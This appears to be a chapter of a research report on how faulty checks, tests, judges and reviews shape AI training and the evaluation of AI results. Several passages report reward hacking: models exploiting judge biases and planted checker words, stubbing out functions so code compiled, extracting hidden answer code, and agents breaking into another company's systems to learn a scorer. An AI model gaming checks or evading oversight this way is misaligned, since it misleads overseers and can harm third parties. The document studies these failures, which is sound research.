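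Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that a new mathematical advisory group confirmed the results, but also that mathematicians still have to assess them. According to Business Standard, the group had a more limited role, helping OpenAI develop good practice for releasing such results. That help is not evidence that the proofs are correct, so as of the release, the manuscripts without Lean proofs had much weaker support than those with them.

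The origin of the results is harder to check than their correctness. OpenAI said a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt, but it did not release the prompts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. A valid Lean proof would still be valid even if OpenAI had misdescribed how it was produced.

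### How often the system is right

Published successes are weak evidence of how often a system succeeds, because its owner chooses what to publish. Suppose two systems have each produced 100 correct proofs, all checked in Lean, out of 105 claimed proofs for the first system and 10,000 for the second. The 100 published proofs are equally good in both cases. But if past results are a fair guide, a new, unchecked proof has about a 95% chance of being correct if it comes from the first system and 1% if it comes from the second.

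The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model tried about 4,000 problems. It therefore produced roughly nine published groups of results for every 100 problems. This is not quite a success rate, since one group can contain several results and some results make progress on a problem without solving it. It also does not show how often the model's claimed proofs were right. Measuring that would require counting the proofs the model presented as complete that later turned out to be wrong, including any that OpenAI rejected before publication.

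The manuscripts with Lean proofs cannot fill this gap, because they may not be typical. In the Kakeya work, AlphaProof could formalise a proof only when the proof was simple enough and Lean's shared library already covered the necessary steps. If the same is true of OpenAI's manuscripts, the results hardest to formalise will be machine-checked last, and their error rate could be higher. Until those results are checked, a mathematician who relies on one still has to read its proof.

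## Experiments and audits: what happens when the check makes mistakes

Few people can state their task precisely enough for Lean to check the answer. Most training with checked rewards relies instead on answer keys, test suites and other language models, all of which make mistakes. Some mistakes only slow a learner down, while others teach it to give wrong answers that pass. The check's error rate alone does not show which will happen.

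### How often checks are wrong

A program that compares final answers with a stored key rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers such programs accept are right, but the programs accept on average only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58%. The share accepted also depends heavily on the checker's settings. One audit rewrote answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested four configurations of common checkers on them. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers and the most lenient 95.2%.

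Unit tests more often accept wrong answers, because they cover only a few inputs. MBPP, one of the collections of Python tasks that Stroebl and colleagues used, has about three tests per task, and MBPP+ later added about a hundred more for each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small language model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the newer ones.

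The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real faults in open-source software, accept some wrong repairs and reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a program searched for wrong repairs that would pass, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled faults. OpenAI's audit of February 2026, as The Decoder reports, covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole collection, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A learner could write a correct repair for one of these problems, fail the tests, and appear worse than the programmers it learned from.

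When nobody can write an exact check, developers often ask a language model to judge the answer. Some give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Such judges usually, but not always, accept too many answers, as these rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey show.

| Check | Material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based comparison with a key | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
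| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical questions | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science questions | 4.4% | 19.8% |

For the two rubric judges, "right" means that a panel of stronger models agreed that the answer met the criterion.

All these rates come from fixed sets of answers and can change when the answers do. One judge without a reference answer caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading models together are equivalent to about two independent votes.

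### How random errors weaken the reward

Suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and makes these errors at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect check. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, J:

J = (1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

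J matters because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If a quarter of the answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. A right answer therefore earns 0.525 more than the average, and a wrong one 0.175 less. With a perfect check, these figures would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors multiply both by 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the average reward equals J times the true reward, plus the false-positive rate. Every answer gets that last term, so comparing answers within a group cancels it.

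GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to work out how fast a model improves on one question. If p is the share of its answers that are wrong, then in the simplest case

speed at which p falls ∝ J · p²(1 − p)² / σ

Wrong answers gradually disappear when J is positive and take over when J is negative. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers.

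Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the problems' test suites as correct and flipped their results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
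|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two checks with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result for the last stage of training, but that result implies that the check with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The formula explains the difference better when applied to the start of training. On a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the formula predicts learning more than twice as fast with the check that makes only false negatives. Passes under that check are rare and always correct, so GRPO gives them a large advantage.

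In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy if training continues long enough. The experiment was too short to confirm this, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open. They also show that with a KL penalty the model settles at a level that depends on J, so extra training can't make up for a lower J.

In other experiments, models also tolerated a lot of random error, but J did not predict how much. Gupta and Joshi describe a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% when none were. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was higher.

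A positive J is a much weaker requirement than the one for overriding a teacher. In the worked example, the teacher is right 95% of the time, and a check that accepted 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones did more harm than good. That check has a J of 0.68, so a learner could improve steadily by training on it. But the learner would not be justified in overriding the teacher whenever the check passed the learner's answer, at least until the learner had become considerably more accurate.

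### Errors that a learner can repeat

A learner can't cause random errors in the check, because they depend only on whether the answer is right. Systematic errors depend on something else in the answer, such as its format or wording. A learner that can produce that feature at will can collect the reward without solving the problem.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error in a controlled experiment. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so the researchers could check every answer exactly. They planted one error at a time in the check and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, the Qwen model got 20.6% of the sums right and the OLMo model 16.2%.

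| Planted error | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
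| Accepts any answer containing a certain computing word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The check that rejected a common format did little damage, because the models switched to another format and kept learning. When a more extreme check rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false negatives give the learner a reason to find another way to answer correctly, which it would not need to do if the check systematically accepted wrong answers.

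The two planted words had such different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. Answers with the polite word usually went on to do the sum properly. With the computing word, the model learned to write a short program that it could not run and then make up the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with a given feature would have earned from an exact check. If it is negative, answers with the feature are worse than average, and rewarding the feature makes the model worse.

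They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases to see what else mattered. One phrase appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. When the check accepted it, accuracy fell to about 2%. Another phrase had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. Accuracy with that phrase reached 89%, because the model learned to do the sums without it and used it less as training went on. With phrases that had a positive conditional advantage, the model tended to stop improving at a mediocre level, once nearly all its answers passed.

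The initial value of J would have been little help in predicting this. If few answers contain the word at first, the check makes few errors and J is close to 1. Once every answer contains it, the check accepts everything and J is zero. Passing the check is then no evidence that an answer is right, so it cannot justify overriding a teacher who is better than the learner. A check with a lower initial error rate can also lead to a worse result. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the check made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the OLMo model ended up much less accurate.

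A learner also has to come across the error before it can repeat it. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never produced the computing word, so the error had almost no effect on it. The base models also did not learn to rely on the word when the check accepted it only half the time. Arithmetic with planted errors is much simpler than most real tasks, but the same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

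### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang studied naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. The original tests determined one copy's reward, and the newer, larger set determined the other's. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and registered the main predictions in advance.

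The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other model, but it scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 other tasks graded with the newer tests. The uncertainty allows for a difference of up to about 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance for calling the harm small. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests did not grow during training, even in a follow-up run of 800 steps.

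Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the newer ones, and judged that 47.6% were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed because of problems with the newer tests, such as inputs that the task did not allow. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, which suggests that training with the original tests left existing errors uncorrected rather than introducing new ones.

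These results may differ from those with the planted words because the errors differed in how widely they applied. The model can learn to use a word that passes on every question, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task gets no reward on the next, so there is no general habit to learn. Also, when right and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training favours neither.

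The result covers only short training runs and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a more general weakness. On the held-out tasks most like the ones with leaky tests, the model trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower, which hints at some harm. Five tasks accounted for most of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in two other model families.

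Zhang's most useful finding for a designer is that the leaks were predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. On the tasks this count flagged, 45.9% of the programs that later earned a reward were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. A check that accepts answers at random has a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it. The gain from random rewards was mostly absent on a newer contest, AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

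Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that GRPO's limit on how much a policy can change in one round favours habits the model already has. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a word's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before the limit applies, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards could therefore strengthen common habits. One of this model's common habits was reasoning in a style like computer code, which worked well on these problems.

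Another explanation is that the model had seen the test during its earlier training. It could write the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave reliable improvement. A third group of researchers argues that the effect of GRPO's limit is too small to explain the gains, and that strong models from several families can benefit from random rewards.

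These explanations could all be partly right, and the experiments used different models, prompts and settings. Whatever the cause, an improvement on an old benchmark does not show that the model learned anything from the check. A comparison with random rewards would help, and is needed most for Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

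Some researchers have removed the outside check altogether. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics question 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. The doubts about that model apply here too.

On two of their three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training on the true answers and roughly doubled the model's average score on three contests. On the third and largest set, the model's accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which earns a perfect reward because 32 identical answers always agree.

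A majority vote can be a useful reward at first even if it usually picks the wrong answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a question 50 times. Three attempts give the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other 46 are wrong, with no answer appearing more than twice. The vote correctly gives those 46 a reward of zero, so 92% of its rewards are right. But it rewards the three matching wrong answers and rejects the one right answer, so J for this question is about −0.06. Training on this question would push the model in the wrong direction despite the high share of correct rewards.

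This gets worse as the model becomes more consistent. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the share of correct rewards under majority voting fell from about 95% to 80% during training. They then also trained the model to judge its own answers, and left out questions where it judged the majority answer to be wrong. This change kept the share of correct rewards above 90% and improved average accuracy by about five points over voting alone. The model's judgement improved without an outside check, but the model learned to judge from the same votes, so it has no independent way to detect a mistake that nearly all its answers share.

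Longer runs suggest that such methods delay the problem. In one large study in the survey, training eventually collapsed with every self-generated reward tested, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Across three models in another study, training on majority votes removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose.

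A little outside information makes a large difference. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a small set of questions with known answers is enough to show when to stop training. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that rewarded a majority answer only if Lean accepted a proof of it. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers. In another experiment, providing the true answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

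Training can also keep the answer key but drop the program that compares answers with it. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it would give the key's answer next. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate model judged its answers. The method extends training to subjects such as law and chemistry, where right answers can take many forms. But it cannot reward a learner for departing from the key, so it does not help when the person who wrote the key was wrong.

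### Rubrics and judges

A rubric adds outside information because a person or a stronger model has written down what a good answer needs. But the judge can misapply the criteria, and the criteria can leave out something important. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment that separated these two problems. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but this did not fix the rubric, since other judges who compared whole answers without it still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of questions.

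On a medical benchmark, rubrics written with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one. Here the human answer is useful for building the check, even if the learner then gives a different answer.

A learner can also exploit a judge's biases. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. In a separate experiment with a judge that gave only a pass or a fail, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more robust, but the models they trained learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure the results. One of these models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test this way. A second judge is therefore a weak safeguard if it shares the first judge's faults.

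### Reward hacking and the remedies

Exploiting a check in this way is called reward hacking. The model earns the reward by a method that the check accepts but its designer did not intend. Models vary widely in how often they do this. In an experiment where models could interfere with their own test, only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In a similar experiment, a small model called Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and honestly solved 1.2% of the problems.

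Models can also learn to cheat from demonstrations. Researchers trained six models to imitate a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real accuracy collapsed. Removing the cheating examples before training prevented this. As in Damani and colleagues' experiment, where 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, the faulty check rewarded the cheating that the demonstrations showed.

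Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly, acting against its developers' intentions on other tasks too. According to Zhang, this spread depends on the model's behaviour counting as cheating. A wrong program that happens to pass a weak test is an honest mistake, so it may not have the same effect, but Zhang's experiment did not test this.

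Researchers have tested several remedies, most of them on one task or a few models. The table gives results from Gupta and Joshi's survey and from Egashira and colleagues.

| Remedy | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Use an exact check at one training step in ten | Models that had got stuck went on improving | Did not prevent collapse, which took an exact check every second step |
| Repair the 18 leakiest MBPP test suites | Removed about half of the rewarded false positives | The leaks in the other suites |
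| Retrain a judge on examples that had fooled it | Prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives | A new search found inputs that it accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time |
| Secure the software that grades AI agents | Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of real successes | Each grader needs separate work |
| Reduce the reward when the model's internal activity resembles cheating | Phi-4-mini's cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | It still solved only 12% of the problems |

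Mistaken rejections are easier to deal with. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small language model that rechecks answers a rule-based check has rejected. Adding this model made training faster and improved the final result, by 2.6 to 2.8 points according to Gupta and Joshi, though each step took about 6% longer. They add that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

Cai and colleagues correct the reward instead of the check. If the error rates are known, they replace each reward r with

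(r − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 1.14, for a pass and −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29, for a fail. A right answer passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1, while the average for a wrong answer is 0. The correction therefore restores the true reward on average, though individual rewards vary more as the divisor J, here 0.7, gets smaller. Another version of the correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a designer can estimate by having a second model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

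Both versions assume that errors do not depend on the content of the answer. In an experiment where the wrong labels came from a model's own typical mistakes, the second version failed even when researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against an error that a learner can exploit. The formula gives little reason to expect either version to work in that case, because if every answer contains the word that the check accepts, J is zero and the correction divides by zero.

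Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a check's errors on the learner's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more reliable check alongside the one that supplies the reward. The measurement at the end matters most for an override, because by then the learner has had thousands of chances to find what the check will accept. In the bug example, the company should test the trained model's repairs on inputs not used in training, such as n = −3, before relying on a pass to replace what its programmers wrote.

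## Field evidence: tasks where the check is partial, slow or disputed

In most of the experiments with faulty checks, researchers also had a better check that showed when the faulty one was wrong. A company that releases a software fix rarely has that better check. It learns how good its tests were from users' complaints, later reviews and newly discovered bugs, which can take months.

### A million assertions and 19 regressions

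Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. It was first written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and small mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a language model to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used.

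The old code was the demonstration, and the new code had to behave the same way. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once for 11 days. When one copy wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so can test either version. On Linux it contains about 60,600 tests, which make 1.39 million comparisons between an actual and an expected result. Sumner merged the new code into the project after every test had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed that the tests were running.

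He had reason to be careful. When he first told the model to make the code compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He noticed and changed the instructions.

The new version still had 19 known regressions, things the old version did correctly and the new one did not, which the team has since fixed. In one, a placeholder value lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. In another, Rust removed a necessary step from the released program but kept it in the debugging version. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, so copying the demonstration closely caused the error.

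The suite also rejected an improvement. One test required Bun to stop with an error when it read a file with tables nested 25,000 deep, because the old program couldn't handle that depth. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the whole file and failed the test.

The passed tests made Sumner confident enough to merge the code and commit the project to Rust, but not to release a new version to everyone. After merging, the team put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review. It also added continuous fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, for every parser, the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The team had already fuzzed other parts of Bun. After 100 billion runs, the new fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes, though some of those faults may have been in the Zig version too.

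Anthropic began shipping the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June 2026. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. This is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about rare security faults, which users would not notice. The count of 19 regressions includes only those that somebody has found.

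### When tests and maintainers disagree

The port had an unusually clear aim, because users wanted the new program to do what the old one did. Most software changes have to satisfy people whose standards the tests don't fully cover. In open-source projects, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The pull requests addressed 95 of the software faults collected in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests, which accept some wrong repairs and reject some right ones. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

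The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

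Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The share of repairs that maintainers accepted hardly changed between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. But many repairs that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality. Test scores alone would have greatly overstated the gain for maintainers.

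METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the newest model in the study was from 2025. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller, earlier study, estimated that repairs passing the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task. The estimate is rough because only four of the repairs examined had passed, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own.

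Both the maintainers' reviews and the tests can be wrong. The maintainers rejected about a third of the repairs that their own projects had accepted. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, because developers write them to confirm one particular change rather than to accept every correct solution.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Human approval becomes a weaker check when people have too much to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and the 196,212 pull requests they opened between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

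By a simple count, they reached the target in April 2026, but other things had also changed at the company. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by the end of the study.

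| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing but not keeping pace with the growth in pull requests.

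The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They do not claim that quality held up, since these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence because the company relaxed its reviewing over the same period.

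*On Autopilot?* (2026) found something similar in open-source projects, where developers closed most pull requests written with AI without an explicit review. It also found that those from people with little stake in the code were merged fastest. A merged change may therefore have had less scrutiny than "merged" suggests. In the bug example, if a reviewer approved n(n + 1)/2 without reading it, the approval would add no evidence beyond the passed tests.

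### One model, three scores

A score can also depend on what evaluators decide to count. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

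| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results on tasks of different lengths and finding where it crosses 50% success. For a strong model, only the longest tasks can determine that point. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks, so the curve could cross almost anywhere.

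METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often a model completes a task by permitted means. But this can understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate it, because a model that copies the answer may not have been able to work it out. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

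In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Even an accurate score on such tasks covers only part of most jobs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people in a real workplace may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. Measurement has also become harder as models have improved, a point Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make in the full title of their November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

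### Research without an answer key

Open research questions have no answer key, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had spent months on the same questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 for use of the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would grade a submission to a leading conference.

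The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents a check by telling them to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' review process never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. A check that rejects bad work can stop someone from relying on it, but the agents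 still had to think of a better study, which they failed to do.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review avoids that bias, but Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which a major conference sent the same papers to two committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate, although a second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on one of the questions in much the same way.

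OpenAI reports better results on smaller pieces of research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the software that serves models to users (25%). These are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems, and the company warns that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. The figures are compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' result, because a person who assigns a three-hour task has already decided it is worth doing.

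### Did the A-Lab make new materials?

In the physical sciences, a check usually involves an instrument and somebody's interpretation of what it measured. The A-Lab, a robotic lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bakes mixtures of powders to make inorganic compounds. Software trained on published recipes suggests the ingredients and temperatures, so the lab's first attempts draw on human demonstrations. If a recipe fails, another program proposes a new one.

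To find out what it has made, the laboratory shines X-rays at the powder. The atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares them with the pattern calculated for the target compound. An attempt counts as a success if the software estimates that the target makes up more than half of the powder. In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

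A group of chemists and materials scientists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined the X-ray data by hand and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Their main objection concerned the order of the atoms. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate like the colours on a chessboard, while a known compound has the same metals in the same positions but mixed at random. Both compounds produce the same strong peaks, and the ordered one also produces some weaker ones, so software that matches mainly the strong peaks can mistake the known compound for the new one. The critics thought this had probably happened in about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

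Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots mixed and heated the powders and often produced something close to the target. The dispute was over identification, the step that turned a pattern into the claim of a new compound.

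This matters for learning as well as for publication, because if the software accepts the wrong compound, the laboratory stops looking for a recipe that would make the right one. Specialists could have done a slower check by examining 41 patterns by hand before anyone announced the results, but they could not do the same for a laboratory that produced thousands.

### Did reinforcement learning design better chips?

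Chip designers face a similar choice between a quick check and a slow one. They must arrange large components, such as memory blocks, so that the connecting wires are short and uncrowded. Specialised software can estimate the speed, size and power use of a finished layout, but this takes hours. Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than the software could evaluate in a reasonable time.

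In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that they had trained a policy to place the components one at a time. They used quick stand-ins for the final measures:

reward = −(wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density)

Here λ and γ set how much crowded wires and crowded components count. The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected components and adding its width and height. If three components are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7, whatever route the wire eventually takes.

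Google's team tested its main claim by evaluating the finished layouts with commercial design software instead of relying on the stand-ins. It reported that the layouts, produced in less than six hours, matched or beat those of human experts on the important measures. Google has since used the method for several generations of its AI chips.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the method on public designs. In 2023, they reported that commercial tools and an older search technique called simulated annealing often did better. They also found that a good score on the stand-ins did not reliably predict a good final layout. Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair because the San Diego team had not first trained the policy on other chips, as Google had, and had used much less computing power and older chip technology.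 *Nature* attached a note about the concerns to the paper in 2023, then removed it and published an addendum the following year.

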